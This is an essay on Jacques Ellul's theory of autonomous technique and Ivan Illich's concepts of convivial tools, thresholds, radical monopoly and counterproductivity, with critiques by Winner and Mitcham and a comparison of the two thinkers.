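# Ivan Illich and Jacques Ellul on technique and autonomous technology

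## Ellul's thesis that technique has become autonomous

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology develops outside the control of the people who make and use it. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner traced the idea through two centuries of writers, from Thomas Carlyle to Kurt Vonnegut, and took his own version of it from the French scholar Jacques Ellul. Ellul had turned a common fear into a sociological theory. Ivan Illich, who read Ellul in 1965, later developed a different theory of how tools and institutions end up working against the people they serve.

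Ellul (1912–1994) spent almost his whole life in Bordeaux, where he taught the history and sociology of institutions from 1944 to 1980. He grew up poor. When he read Marx as a student in 1930, he felt he finally knew why his father was out of work, and Marx remained the main influence on his sociology even though he rejected communism. In the same years he became a Protestant, and from then on he wrote theology alongside sociology. The Vichy government dismissed him from his teaching post in 1940. He farmed for the rest of the war and helped Jewish families and resistance fighters reach the free zone. After the war he sat on the Bordeaux city council for less than a year and, as Matlack (2014) recounts in *Confronting the Technological Society*, came away convinced that politicians are powerless against the bureaucracy. His best-known book, *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*, received almost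 no notice when it appeared in 1954. The 1964 English translation, *The Technological Society*, found far more readers in the United States than the original had in France. He published a sequel in 1977, translated into English in 1980 as *The Technological System*.

Illich (1926–2002), an Austrian-born Catholic priest and social critic, was for some years much more famous than Ellul. In *Tool & Technology*, Chastenet, who worked as Ellul's assistant and interviewed both men, says Illich was most popular in the early 1970s. Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* came out in 1973, and *Energy and Equity*, a book on transport, came out a year later. Illich used "tool" to mean any rationally designed means, from a hammer to a school system.

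### What technique covers

In a note for the American edition, Ellul defined technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency". He meant the most efficient methods available at the time, in any area of life. A lathe embodies technique, as do an army's supply schedule, an advertising campaign and a method of teaching children to read. Elwell's chapter *The Sociology of Technique* (2026) sorts Ellul's cases into three fields: economic life, the organisation of bodies such as courts and armies, and "human technique", which is applied to people themselves, as in propaganda or medicine. Technicians follow much the same procedure in all three. They take the goal as given, list the available means, estimate the cost of each and its chance of success, and recommend the most efficient. Work that people once did by habit or feel comes to depend on calculation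 and specialists.

Machines are the clearest case of technique, and Ellul called the machine "the ideal toward which technique strives". But he thought the new ways of organising people mattered more than the mechanical inventions and mostly came before them.

Ellul considered "technology" a poor translation of "technique". In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) reserves "technology" for the study of technique and criticizes French intellectuals who copy the English habit of using it for technique itself. (His English translator used it anyway, so it appears in quotations from that book.) Winner thought the everyday English meaning of "technology" had become about as broad as Ellul's "technique". Webster's dictionary defined technology in 1909 as the science of the industrial arts and in 1961 as the totality of means by which a people supplies its material culture, and ordinary speech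 has since broadened the meaning further. Winner objected only to Ellul's phrase "absolute efficiency".

Ellul's thesis concerns one period of history. In older societies, he held, people could refuse a tool or move out of a government's reach, and efficiency was one motive among several, so that even early sewing machines were decorated with cast-iron flowers. He traced the change to conditions that came together by the nineteenth century: a long accumulation of technical experience, a growing population, an economy both stable and adaptable, and a general intention to exploit whatever was technically possible. The most important condition, he thought, was what he called the plasticity of society. Churches, guilds and extended families had lost much of their power to forbid, and enclosure of the common land had pushed peasants into the cities. These are ordinary historical causes, and Ellul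 thought technique became autonomous only after they had taken effect.

### From the one best way to autonomy

The 1954 book lists seven characteristics of modern technique. Ellul discusses rationality and artificiality only briefly, since other scholars had written about them at length, and bases his argument on the other five.

*Automatism* describes how people choose between methods. Once a manager or engineer has measured which method is most efficient, they have nothing left to decide and merely record the result. Competition enforces this, because an organisation that keeps a slower method falls behind. Ellul knew of counterexamples, such as companies that shelve inventions until their old machines have paid for themselves, or use patents to protect an inferior product. He read these as capitalism holding technique back, and agreed with Marx that capitalism would lose in the end. It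 has not lost yet, and as long as firms can shelve a better method for the sake of profit, automatism looks more like a strong pressure than a rule.

Technique grows without a plan, which Ellul calls *self-augmentation*. Thousands of people in every trade make small improvements, which together matter more than the work of any single genius. An advance in one field contributes to others, as the internal combustion engine did to the car and the submarine. The problems that techniques cause also lead to new techniques. In one of Ellul's examples, kitchen waste-disposal units flush food into the rivers and kill fish, and the damage calls for further techniques to deal with it. He drew two laws from this: technical progress within a given civilisation is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically, because the number of possible combinations rises with the number of techniques. Winner points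 out a restriction that critics tend to miss: Ellul makes the claim only for techniques as a whole, and any one of them may stall.

Ellul then argues that techniques form a single whole. They share a common character whatever their purpose, and they depend on one another, so nobody can keep the good uses and discard the bad. For example, telephone taps and files on suspects help the police catch criminals, and they work better the more people they cover. A police force that wants only to do its job well therefore ends up watching everyone, without any tyrant having ordered it. In the sequel, Ellul illustrates this interdependence more literally with a comparison of factories taken from the writer Georges Seurat. In the old factory, stocks of material separated the workshops, so a breakdown in one left the others running. In the new factory, each stage has a single large machine that feeds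 the next stage without a break, and computers carry information from every stage, often to one control room.

*Universalism* is the spread of technique and technicians across the world. Ellul argues that this spread reinforces itself. Factory work exported to a settled society loosens family and village ties, creating the same social plasticity that had let technique flourish in Europe.

*Autonomy* is the last item on the list and the boldest. Ellul denies that economics or politics sets the direction of technical change, and calls technique "the prime mover of all the rest". His clearest example is automation. He argues that it became technically possible first, and that industry and the armed forces found economic or strategic reasons for adopting it afterward. He extends the claim to morality, saying that people judge a technique by its efficiency and accept no other standard as grounds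 for stopping it. In the sequel, *The Technological System*, he goes further, writing that technology "maps its own route" and is "an end in itself" (quoted in Elwell's chapter on the book). Yet he also concedes there that no technology can develop outside a given economic, political and intellectual context, and that it will fail without the right conditions. These statements are consistent only if autonomy means that the context can permit or block a technique but not choose its direction, which is a narrower claim than "prime mover" suggests.

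In 1977 Ellul rearranged the list, moving autonomy from last place to first. He separated the characteristics of the technical phenomenon, such as autonomy, unity and universality, from those of technical progress, including self-augmentation and automatism. He dropped rationality and artificiality from the chapter headings and added acceleration and "causal progression and absence of finality", meaning that each technical step follows from earlier steps and aims at no further goal. Chastenet's summary of some forty years of Ellul's writing lists ten features of the phenomenon and four of progress, the fourth being ambivalence.

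### Ambivalence

According to Ellul's doctrine of ambivalence, a technique's good and bad effects arrive together, whatever the user intends. Ellul thus rejects the common view that a technique is neutral, like a knife that can cut a chop or kill a neighbour, and that everything depends on the user. Chastenet sets the doctrine out as four claims, each of which can be illustrated by nuclear power.

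Every advance has drawbacks. A nuclear reactor produces electricity without smoke, but it leaves spent fuel that someone must guard for a very long time. What is new is not always worth as much as what it eliminates. The losses Chastenet names include quiet and the beauty of landscapes, which people seldom count.

Ellul also claims that technical progress raises greater problems than it solves, partly because its harms are often irreversible. This is the weakest of the four claims because it needs a common scale for comparing the problems before and after, and Ellul's general argument doesn't provide one. A country that replaces coal with nuclear reactors exchanges a certain and continuous harm for a rare and possibly vast one, and reasonable people rank those harms differently. Chastenet explains the claim more mildly, saying that oil, gas and nuclear power have known dangers but every source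 of energy has drawbacks.

The argument depends mostly on the third claim, that the harms are inseparable from the benefits. The more powerful a machine is, the worse its accidents, and a reactor is useful because it concentrates so much energy in one place. Better engineering can make an accident less likely, but it cannot remove the concentrated energy that would make one serious.

Finally, the effects of an advance are unforeseeable, and more so as technique grows. With nuclear power "we live among volcanoes", in the phrase Chastenet quotes. An accident will come, and the question is where and when. The example fits the claim a little awkwardly, because everybody expects an accident of this kind. But nobody can know the place and date beforehand, and people would need to know them to avoid it.

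### Fatalism, and the abstraction that acts

Ellul wrote sentences such as "Technique tolerates no judgment from without and accepts no limitation." Read literally, such sentences give an abstraction a will and leave human beings able only to watch. Critics have objected to this for as long as Ellul has been known in English.

In March 1962 the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* brought about two dozen experts to Santa Barbara, California, to discuss technology for a week. Ellul did not attend, but he sent a long essay summarising his book, and Matlack reports the reactions to it. Walter Ong, a Jesuit and professor of English, agreed with much of it but said that "he makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, had few objections except that the notion of technique was too broad. Robert Watson-Watt, a pioneer of radar, blamed Ellul's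 pessimism on "a diet of printed paper" and contrasted that diet with his own upbringing among wood shavings and brass filings.

Watson-Watt's joke does not weaken the argument. Piel's point is more serious, and later critics made it more precise. One sociologist complained that nobody could falsify the thesis because it was largely true by definition. If every efficient method is technique, and every social change involves some method, then the claim that technique drives social change rules nothing out. Ellul sometimes writes as if this did not trouble him, claiming that jazz, Montessori schooling and professional sport all serve technique.

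Winner makes Ong's monster easier to deal with by restating self-augmentation so that only people have a will. On his reading, technique expands rapidly when three conditions hold: people everywhere are willing to seek and use innovations, organised bodies of researchers and technicians exist in every technical field, and there is a stock of existing techniques to combine and modify. Each invention then has a time at which somebody is almost bound to make it. Winner traces this approach to Émile Durkheim, the founder of a school of sociology that treats society as a reality with characteristics of its own. A suicide rate is a fact about a society even though every suicide is a separate act, and Ellul treats the rate of technical progress in the same way.

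Winner recognised that a theorist who starts from the collective level may "discover" that individuals do not matter when the theory has merely left them out. So he looked for evidence from people inside the process. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber had collected cases of simultaneous invention, among them the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both invented in 1876. Werner Heisenberg, in Allied captivity when he heard of Hiroshima, told his fellow physicists that if Otto Hahn had not discovered fission, Fermi or Joliot might have done so a few years later. J. Robert Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that one could argue against the hydrogen bomb programme of 1949, whose technical merits were doubtful, but that the 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

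Oppenheimer's testimony is the most telling of these because it is a participant's account of automatism, in which the moral debate ended once the engineering problem became solvable. Heisenberg had a motive for believing that he and Hahn were replaceable, and Winner himself rejects a similar excuse from Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who partly blamed runaway technology for Nazi crimes. Simultaneous invention supports the claim that inventions come when the conditions are ripe, but it offers little evidence about whether a society must then adopt them.

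Winner also thought Ellul was wrong on several points. He argued that science and technique are not identical, that discovery proceeds more by conflict and changes of direction than by steady accumulation, and that what happens in a laboratory differs from what happens when people put a discovery to use. Ellul makes the last point himself in his sequel, published in French the same year, where he mocks futurists who mistake a few experiments for tomorrow's daily life and forget the economic, political and moral obstacles.

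Another objection concerns who benefits from technology. Winner quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending, who held that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and that talk of runaway weapons hides the officials who order them. Elwell makes a related point using the history of computing. The American military wanted faster artillery calculations and got the ENIAC computer, and the Department of Defense later paid for the network that grew into the internet. Ellul could answer that once such machines existed, every large organisation had to adopt them. That would explain why the machines spread, but not why they came before others, and the state and its budget seem to be real causes of that.

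Ellul answers the charge of fatalism in his foreword to the American edition. He writes that he is extrapolating, that events may prove him wrong, and that things will go as he describes only "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself". He does not deny individual freedom, but says that it is not visible at the most general level of analysis. Chastenet also treats the thesis as limited in scope. He takes it as a sociological finding about modern technique in Western societies since the First World War, when states first mobilised everything from schools to churches, and not as a claim about all times and places. Winner likewise reads the other great critics of technology, including the American historian Lewis Mumford, as holding that people once had freedom over technical change and gave it up.

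The reply clears Ellul of fatalism as a doctrine, but it is hard to reconcile with the book itself, where he describes irreversibility and geometric growth as laws. He also says in the foreword that individuals' acts have no influence here and now on social mechanisms, so it is hard to see who is supposed to assert himself. Perhaps only a collective change would count. John Wilkinson, the translator, took the extreme passages as deliberate reductions to absurdity. Matlack, a sympathetic reader, still thinks the book's worst fault may be that it is hard to tell when Ellul is reporting facts and when he is pushing a logic to its end. Ellul said that his theological books, which discuss freedom and hope, were the other half of the argument, but he never mentions this in *The Technological Society*.

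Ellul came closest to a remedy in later essays, where he proposed an "ethics of nonpower", by which people would agree not to do everything they are able to do. In Winner's terms, that would remove the first of the three conditions, the universal willingness to take up whatever is new. Winner could find only one recent trial of it, in 1974 and 1975, when an international group of molecular biologists suspended part of their research on DNA because of its possible dangers. They soon decided that the existing safeguards were adequate and resumed the research.

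## Illich's account of tools and the thresholds they cross

Ellul's ethics of nonpower was a call for people to hold back, while Illich asked how far a tool can grow before it stops serving its users. Illich thought that both machines and institutions help people up to a point and harm them beyond it.

### What makes a tool convivial

In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) uses the word "tools" for rationally designed means, including "artifacts or rules, codes or operators". Drills, syringes, power stations and corn flake factories are all tools. A marriage law is also a tool, because legislators designed it deliberately, as engineers design a road network. Things such as basic food are not tools in a culture that does not treat them as open to redesign.

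A tool is convivial to the extent that anybody can use it easily, as often or as seldom as they wish, for a purpose they choose. Using it must not require a certificate or prevent others from using it equally, and its existence must not oblige anybody to use it. Most hand tools meet these conditions, as does a public library at its best. A compulsory school system fails nearly all of them. Pupils cannot choose when to attend or for what purpose, and leaving early hurts their job prospects.

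Conviviality comes in degrees, and Illich did not want to abolish everything that falls short. He would keep trains, even though they have to run on rails and to a timetable, along with some schools and some fast transport between cities. He cared about the balance between tools that create the demand they satisfy and tools that let people pursue their own ends. He did not object to advanced engineering either, since he named the telephone as a convivial tool. The law can also take away the conviviality a tool has by design. Illich classed the dentist's drill as a hand tool, but licensing confines it to one profession.

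### Medicine and its two thresholds

Medicine is Illich's model case. Around 1913, he writes, a patient with one of the standard diseases first had a better than even chance of effective treatment from a medical graduate. This was medicine's first threshold, or "watershed," as he usually calls it. Many of the gains of that period came from cheap, simple things such as clean water, quinine for malaria, insulin that diabetics could inject themselves, soap, toothbrushes and condoms. People could also measure the gains, for example by counting infant deaths.

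Illich gave doctors only a small part of the credit for the great fall in deaths, which he attributed mainly to changes in sanitation, farming and trade. In *Medical Nemesis*, his book on health care, Illich (1976) supports this with the record of tuberculosis in New York. The death rate there fell by almost half between 1812 and 1882, when Robert Koch isolated the bacillus. It had fallen by more than 90 percent in total before antibiotics came into routine use.

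The second threshold came in the mid-1950s, when it became evident that medicine was creating new kinds of disease. Illich lists drug-resistant microbes, genetic damage from X-rays before birth, and patients whom machines kept alive longer without making them well. He gave first place among iatrogenic (doctor-caused) diseases to the pretence that doctors were providing superior health. Professionals shut relatives out of the care of the pregnant, the sick and the dying, and demand for medical services then grew faster than hospitals could meet it.

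Illich describes the crossing in economic terms. As medicine nears the second threshold, each further step of professionalization adds less to most people's physical well-being. Past the threshold, further steps cause more suffering for larger numbers of people.

Illich says that his argument does not depend on the exact years. It does depend on a turn for the worse, and he has less evidence for that than for the first threshold. A statistician could check the odds of effective treatment in 1913. Illich himself says that no quantitative standard could add up the harms after 1955, such as loneliness, illusion and social control. Life expectancy, the most obvious measure, kept rising in rich countries for decades. He would not have accepted length of life as the measure of health, and he did not object to vaccination or basic care. The second threshold therefore rests on a judgement about what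 health is, and people who disagree with that judgement will not see a threshold.

### What carries a tool past the second threshold

A tool's early success contributes to its later failure. At the first threshold, a new method measurably solves a clearly stated problem. Later, Illich argues, the profession that earned the credit uses its record to claim more of society's resources for goals that it sets and revises itself. When the results disappoint, the usual response is to call for more of the same, which Illich summarizes as "The cure for bad management is more management."

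Professional control grows at the same time. In medicine, tools became simpler while doctors' training became longer and their monopoly stricter. In Massachusetts in 1945, owners had built 32 percent of one-family homes themselves or taken full responsibility for the work. By 1970 the share was 11 percent, although the tools and materials available to amateur builders had improved. Illich blames unions, building codes, mortgage rules and markets for the decline.

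Energy use adds to the concentration of power. A human body burns about 2,500 calories a day, four-fifths of them just to stay alive. A ruler who wanted more power once had to command more people, because each could supply only a little energy. Engines removed that limit. Illich put the ratio of human to mechanical power at 1 to 15 in China and 1 to 300 in the United States. As machines get bigger, fewer people control them. For example, there are always fewer crane operators than people with wheelbarrows.

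The cause Illich analysed most closely is radical monopoly, in which one type of product dominates so completely that people can no longer meet a need for themselves. Cars have a radical monopoly in Los Angeles, whoever makes them, because they have practically ruled out getting around on foot or by bicycle. An ordinary monopoly gives one company control of a market, but a thirsty person who finds only Coca-Cola on the shelf can still drink water.

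Illich also watched a radical monopoly form around burial in Mexico. A generation earlier, families had done everything after a death except dig the grave and bless the body. During the 1960s funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and sold packages that included the casket, the church service and embalming. By the time he wrote, legislators were making the undertaker's services compulsory. He thought people generally discover a radical monopoly too late, partly because nobody gains much by resisting alone. Many people who oppose cars, for example, still drive them.

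These causes reinforce one another. Once people cannot do without a product, they buy more of it, and the rising sales look like further proof that it works.

Radical monopoly is also one of the five threats Illich lists for societies past the second threshold. The others are biological degradation, or damage to the natural environment; overprogramming, in which people learn less from living and more from instruction; polarization, the gathering of power in a few hands; and obsolescence, in which forced change cuts people off from their traditions. He then adds a sixth, frustration, in which a tool defeats its own purpose. Frustration sets in at a much lower level of power than the rest, and can occur even when the tool threatens neither life nor liberty.

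### The car at walking pace

Illich's best-known example of such a tool is the car. In *Energy and Equity*, which he first published in *Le Monde* in 1973, Illich estimates that the "model American male" gives more than 1,600 hours a year to his car. The total covers driving, sitting in traffic and looking for parking. It also covers the hours he works to pay for instalments, fuel, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. It leaves out, as *Ivan Illich on Cars*, a reprint of the passage, goes on to say, the time he spends in hospitals, traffic courts and garages. In return he travels 7,500 miles:

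7,500 miles ÷ 1,600 hours ≈ 4.7 miles per hour

The French edition, *Énergie et équité* (1975), gives a different distance for the same 1,600 hours. It puts the total at 10,000 kilometres, which is 6.25 kilometres or about 3.9 miles per hour. Illich puts walking speed at three to four miles per hour, so the car is about as fast as walking or slightly faster. He says people in countries without a transport industry move at about the same speed but spend only 3 to 8 percent of their society's time on it. The French edition puts the American share at 28 percent. This roughly fits the other figures, since 1,600 hours is 27 percent of the 5,840 waking hours in a year, assuming sixteen a day.

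The result depends heavily on how many hours the driver works to pay for the car. At an average of 25 miles per hour, driving 7,500 miles takes 300 hours, so most of the 1,600 hours must go on parking, waiting and above all earning. A contributor to the website Resilience calculated in the mid-1980s that a car would cost about six weeks' wages a year more than a bicycle, or about 240 hours of work. Adding 300 hours of driving gives a total of 540 hours and a speed of about 14 miles per hour, which is three times Illich's figure but no faster than a good cyclist. A richer driver's speed would be higher because each hour of work pays for more of the car.

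Even at 4.7 miles per hour, the car has not obviously failed, since a walker would need at least 1,875 hours to cover the same 7,500 miles. To show that it has failed, Illich must also claim that fast vehicles create the distances they cover. He writes that in Brazil the ambulance has moved the doctor's office farther away than anyone can carry a sick child. He also points out that passenger mileage in Western countries grew about a hundredfold in the fifty years after the first railway. But that growth must include many journeys that people were glad to make, and the total does not separate them from journeys that people had to make because distances had grown.

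Illich places the threshold for traffic at 15 miles per hour. Once some public conveyance went faster than that, he argues, time and space became scarcer and equity declined. He supports the claim about equity with evidence from Mexico. In the 1930s the government connected villages by dirt roads, and slow trucks carried passengers and goods together, so a peasant could ride to market with his pig. After 1945 the money went into highways between a few large centres. Illich reports that in two Mexican states studied in 1970, fewer than 1 percent of people had travelled more than 15 miles in any one hour that year.

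### Counterproductivity

In *Medical Nemesis*, Illich calls an institution counterproductive when its use deprives society of what it exists to provide, as happens with the car. He distinguishes this from two other burdens that people confuse with it.

Diminishing returns mean that each additional dollar buys less than the one before. A city that keeps building roads may gain a little less mobility from each new one, but it still gains some. External costs are harms, such as noise, exhaust fumes and injuries, that a traveller imposes on others and that the fare or the price of fuel doesn't include. Governments and insurers can add some of these costs to the price. Insurance already does this for collisions, and a fuel tax could pay for treating cancers that exhaust fumes cause.

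With counterproductivity, the loss is of mobility itself and occurs within the traffic system. Illich argues that people meet any need both through what they buy and through what they do for themselves. They ride in vehicles but also walk and cycle, and they take medicines but also rest and look after one another. The two can support each other, as when a factory makes bicycles or X-ray equipment. But heavy traffic pushes cyclists off the road, and prescription rules keep people from getting remedies they once used at home. If what people buy grows by disabling what they do for themselves faster than it replaces it, the combined total falls. Official figures don't show this fall because they count passenger-miles and medical treatments but not walks or nights spent at a sick child's bedside.

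An economist could reply that when traffic drives a cyclist off the road, this is an external cost like any other, and that a charge on drivers would correct it. Illich answers that higher fuel prices reduce the damage but make each mile more of a privilege. The charge also would not bring the shops back within walking distance, at least not soon. So even if the economist classifies the harm correctly, the distinction is useful in practice because it identifies a loss that compensation does not repair.

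### Who powers a tool and who guides it

Illich explained part of the change by looking at how tools work. A person using a hand tool supplies both the energy and the guidance. With a power tool, some or all of the energy comes from outside the body. The philosopher Carl Mitcham (1991), in an essay also titled *Tools for Conviviality*, set this out as a table with two rows and then extended it to four:

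| Type of tool | Immediate source of energy | Immediate source of guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Hand tools | Individual human beings | Individual human beings |
| Premodern machines | Groups of people, animals, wind or water | Individual human beings |
| Modern machines | Steam | Individual human beings, and mechanical controls that other people command |
| Cybernetic devices | Electricity | Electronic controls |

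Further down the table, the user stops supplying first the energy and then the guidance. Woodcutters can tell at once that an axe is blunt because they feel it in their arms and hear a thud instead of a crack, while the operator of a large machine has to read a gauge. In Illich's own example, a jet pilot supplies a negligible share of the plane's power and follows data that a computer has already processed.

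A tool becomes independent of its user in the sense that it needs less and less from that person to run. Mitcham makes this claim only about users, not makers. Passengers on a driverless train do not move or steer it, but engineers designed its controls and a company sets its timetable.

Mitcham also thinks the table contradicts Illich's statement that conviviality does not depend on how advanced a tool is, because it shows traditional tools as more convivial than modern machines. But he allows that kitchen appliances and personal computers may restore some of the individual control that steam-powered factories took away. If so, conviviality has not declined steadily, and Illich's statement is at least partly right.

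The table has no place for a school or a hospital, which leads to Mitcham's main objection. By calling both hammers and schools "tools", Illich obscures the fact that they become unconvivial in different ways. In an institution, the number of people dealing with one another and the structure of the chain of command matter, while the amount of energy hardly does. Illich can reply that cars and schools affect people in the same way, since both leave them unable to do something they once did for themselves. That justifies using one test for both, but it does not identify a common cause or remedy. A ceiling on energy could slow traffic to the speed of a bicycle without changing compulsory schooling.

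### Locating a threshold

The difference in mechanisms also makes it hard to say where a threshold lies. Illich proposed a procedure he called counterfoil research, because it runs against what experts usually study. People must first accept that energy use needs a limit. Researchers then find the range in which the critical amount lies. Finally, each community decides how much inequity, hurry and conditioning it will tolerate in exchange for powerful machines.

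Illich gave a specific figure only for traffic. For energy in general, he placed the critical amount per person far above the power then available to four-fifths of humanity and far below what a Volkswagen driver commands. That range is too wide for any government to write into law. He left part of the gap open on purpose because he wanted political decisions, not experts, to settle how far below the danger point a society should stay. But voters can weigh a harm only if they know how it grows as the tool grows, and outside traffic Illich mostly gives them examples.

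Two computer scientists, Quinton and Stefani, recently met the same difficulty in *Conviviality for Digital Degrowth*. They apply Illich's five threats to digital technology and find all of them. For example, its energy demand keeps rising despite large gains in efficiency, and every other critical infrastructure now depends on it. Yet in the mid-1970s, Lee Felsenstein and other pioneers of the personal computer cited Illich and presented their machines as a convivial alternative. On Illich's account, computing seems to have crossed its second threshold since then. Quinton and Stefani do not say when, and they call the limits of digital conviviality an open question.

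It can be hard to decide whether a network is convivial. Anyone with the skill can write new programs for the internet, and much of its software is open for all to read and change, which should make it convivial. But it also depends on specialists and on factories around the world. The telephone network of the 1970s was closed to such tinkering, yet Illich approved of it. Quinton and Stefani consider whether he was wrong about the telephone or whether a system can make up for being closed by offering one simple service. They leave this open too, along with how people can keep their autonomy when electronic controls guide a device, a problem that machine learning makes worse.

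Their most practical proposal is for office software that workers can interrupt, undo or disconnect without harming themselves or the people they serve. An office could test this for a day without knowing any critical speed or quantity. If the work collapsed, the staff would learn that they could no longer work without the tool, but not when they had become dependent on it.

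## Where the two accounts agree and differ, and how Mumford compares

Illich and Ellul both denied that a tool is neutral until somebody decides how to use it. Ellul did so through his doctrine of ambivalence, while Illich thought the tool itself shapes the person using it. Illich wrote that accountants at computers and policemen in patrol cars look and act alike all over the world, but clerks with pens and policemen with nightsticks still differ from region to region.

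They also agreed that means turn into ends. In Illich's account, hospitals and schools set their own goals and keep raising them. Ellul's example is a February 1970 NASA report on what to do after the Apollo programme. As he describes it, the report dealt with how to make missions cheaper and "man in space" profitable. The rockets already existed, so the planners looked for uses for them.

Neither man thought that a change of ownership would solve the problem. Illich warned that people who condemn the Ford Motor Company only for making Ford rich will go on believing that the same factory could make the public rich. He thought motorway networks, strip mines and compulsory schools were destructive whether shareholders, the state or a workers' commune owned them. Ellul quotes an admission in a 1968 Marxist text that socialism had ended neither the split between managing work and doing it nor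 industry's tendency to devastate nature. Illich gave ownership a little more weight. He wrote that public ownership must be complemented by public decisions about the basic structure of tools, whereas Ellul thought the technical system was ultimately the same under capitalism and socialism.

### What Ellul took from Illich

Ellul cites *Tools for Conviviality* four times in *The Technological System*, always in the notes. In one note he credits Illich with "an excellent view of the technological system" and quotes his remark that the energy supply of a modern society imposes the ideology of the dominant group with a force no priest or banker could have imagined. The remark is partly about who dominates whom, but Ellul uses it only as evidence that a technological system exists.

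In another note, Ellul praises Illich for seeing how techniques depend on one another. High-yield seeds, for example, needed a chemist's fertilizer and an educator's instruction, so only a minority of farmers could grow them. Ellul also borrows Illich's point that building codes in Latin America made housing scarcer by prescribing how people must build, even though the codes set lower standards than those of rich countries. He uses this as an example of means becoming ends.

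The longest of the four notes contains Ellul's warmest agreement with Illich and his only real disagreement. Ellul credits Illich with distinguishing thresholds from limits. In Ellul's reading, a threshold is a condition of survival, such as the supply of drinking water, while a limit is something people choose for themselves, and these choices give a culture its character. He says that Illich's thinking on this "coincides with mine" and that nothing is as fundamental as the problem of voluntary limits. But he doubts that a technical society could adopt such limits, because setting them, which would be the only genuine control over technology, is "the very contradiction of the system".

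Ellul also complained that Illich's vocabulary was imprecise and wondered whether the French translation was to blame. It probably was not, since Mitcham reports that Illich rewrote the French edition himself. Ellul's use of "threshold" in this note differs from Illich's two watersheds, which are points in the history of a particular tool. In his later book *The Technological Bluff*, Ellul called Illich "the best if not the first" of the writers who emphasized thresholds.

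### One linked whole or many tools

According to Mitcham, Ellul was mainly interested in technical action, so his list of characteristics fits institutions better than physical objects. Illich examined the tool itself and asked where its energy and guidance came from.

Ellul explained why he did not judge technologies one by one when he criticized the American anarchist Murray Bookchin. Bookchin had argued that some modern technologies would allow small, decentralized and more humane production. Ellul found this "totally obvious" but irrelevant, because he thought Bookchin had confused what a technology makes possible with what a society does with it. Ellul wrote that the system has its own law of development, which works against the potential of any single technology. Elsewhere he dismissed hopes for smaller companies and little factories scattered through the countryside as "consoling ideologies".

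Illich held much the same hope as Bookchin. He thought the same scientific knowledge could serve two opposite purposes. A society could use its limited resources to send millions of viewers the colour image of one performer, or to give many people free access to the records of their choice. He attributed its repeated choice of the first to "an ideological prejudice", not to science. Ellul's objection to Bookchin therefore also applies to Illich, although Ellul does not raise it against him in any of the four notes.

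They differ in a similar way over whether people can keep the good side of technique and drop the bad. Ellul said they could not. Illich wanted to sort tools, excluding some and tolerating others. He even applied to convivial tools the knife comparison that Ellul rejected. He wrote that when a profession monopolizes a simple tool, the abuse no more changes the tool's nature than a murder changes the nature of a knife. So he denied that cars and schools were neutral but came close to saying that pliers and libraries were. This makes some sense, because a tool that leaves its purpose to the user has less influence on what the user does. But it makes Illich's rejection of neutrality a matter of degree, whereas Ellul rejected the neutrality of every technique.

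### The telephone

The telephone network is a good test of this difference because Illich called it convivial. Anyone with a coin can call whomever they choose, whether to do business, declare love or pick a quarrel, and no official can decide what they say. Illich also considered the postal service and a typical Mexican market convivial. The telephone needs advanced engineering, the post mostly needs organization, and the market runs on custom with hardly any planning. He concluded that conviviality does not depend on a tool's technical level.

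Mitcham's doubt about this conclusion rests on his table of energy and guidance, in which users contribute less as tools become more advanced. The telephone only partly fits the table, because a power station supplies the energy but the callers decide what to say. Mitcham himself treats the telephone as convivial at first, and describes how people lost the active use of electronic communication as it moved to radio and television. Telephone and television both need sophisticated electronics, but only the telephone lets an ordinary user reply, so Illich seems to be right about the individual call.

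The network as a whole is harder to defend. Illich concedes that a telephone system can carry only certain kinds of message and needs a central administration even if it serves a single area. He also noticed that computers could tie up the lines and crowd out conversations, which he called a misuse of the company's licence. Ellul would have expected this misuse. He describes a laboratory machine that measured twelve components of a blood sample at once. Doctors who needed one result asked for all twelve because it was so easy, and he estimated that 99 percent of the examinations were useless. A company whose computers can use the telephone lines is in much the same position.

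If all techniques are linked, whether one tool can stay below its threshold depends on the direction of the links. A bicycle needs steel mills and rubber factories, but its owner can still leave it in the shed. The problem arises when other activities come to need the tool. Once employers and clinics assume that everybody has a telephone, people without one lose jobs and appointments. Even if the telephone itself hasn't changed, it no longer meets Illich's condition that a tool's existence must not oblige anybody to use it.

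Illich described the process in other cases. People without cars could not get to planes, he wrote, and people without plane tickets could not get to convention hotels. He also mentioned that letter writing was becoming a lost art, though he did not ask whether the telephone had contributed. He would allow fast trains between cities if their layout did not force the same speed on every other route. This suggests that a tool can stay below its threshold if a society stops other activities from depending on it. Inspecting the tool alone will not show whether other activities depend on it, so Illich needs some of Ellul's analysis to apply his own test. Ellul's laws leave room for a single tool to be an exception.

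### Limits by vote and lawsuit

Illich proposed a politics of tools whose main purpose would be to exclude designs that threaten survival, justice or work that people define for themselves. Each of these values needs its own limits, since people can survive in prison, and a society can share its products fairly while its tools enslave everyone equally. He did not prescribe a form of government or a final list of permitted tools. He expected "a series of temporary agreements" about particular limits, which people would keep adjusting as their interests and knowledge changed.

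Illich placed unusual trust in the courts. He considered adversary procedure, in which two opposing sides argue a case before someone who must decide it, the model tool for citizens defending their liberties against industry. He compared it to ordinary English, which people can use for their own purposes. Mitcham notes that Illich recommended such lawsuits before they became common among anti-nuclear and environmental campaigners. Counterfoil research would support this politics by detecting early signs that a tool was becoming harmful.

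Ellul refused on principle to offer a programme. He wrote that if he presented solutions, he too "would be contributing to the technological totalization", by which he meant the closing of the system around every part of life. He also had little faith in the law. When the French writer Gerald Messadié proposed legal limits on computerized files about private citizens, Ellul asked who would be able to apply them and concluded, "Law has lost its grip!"

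Ellul did not expect much from elections either. In September 1976 the Swedish politician Thorbjörn Fälldin won power after promising that the country would have no nuclear plants by 1985. Writing soon afterwards, Ellul noted that the new government had appointed commissions and only postponed the start of a finished plant until the following spring. The nuclear industry employed ten thousand people, and giving it up would have meant strict controls on energy use. He thought it was almost impossible to cancel a technically sound project unless a whole society changed direction and accepted austerity and an end to development.

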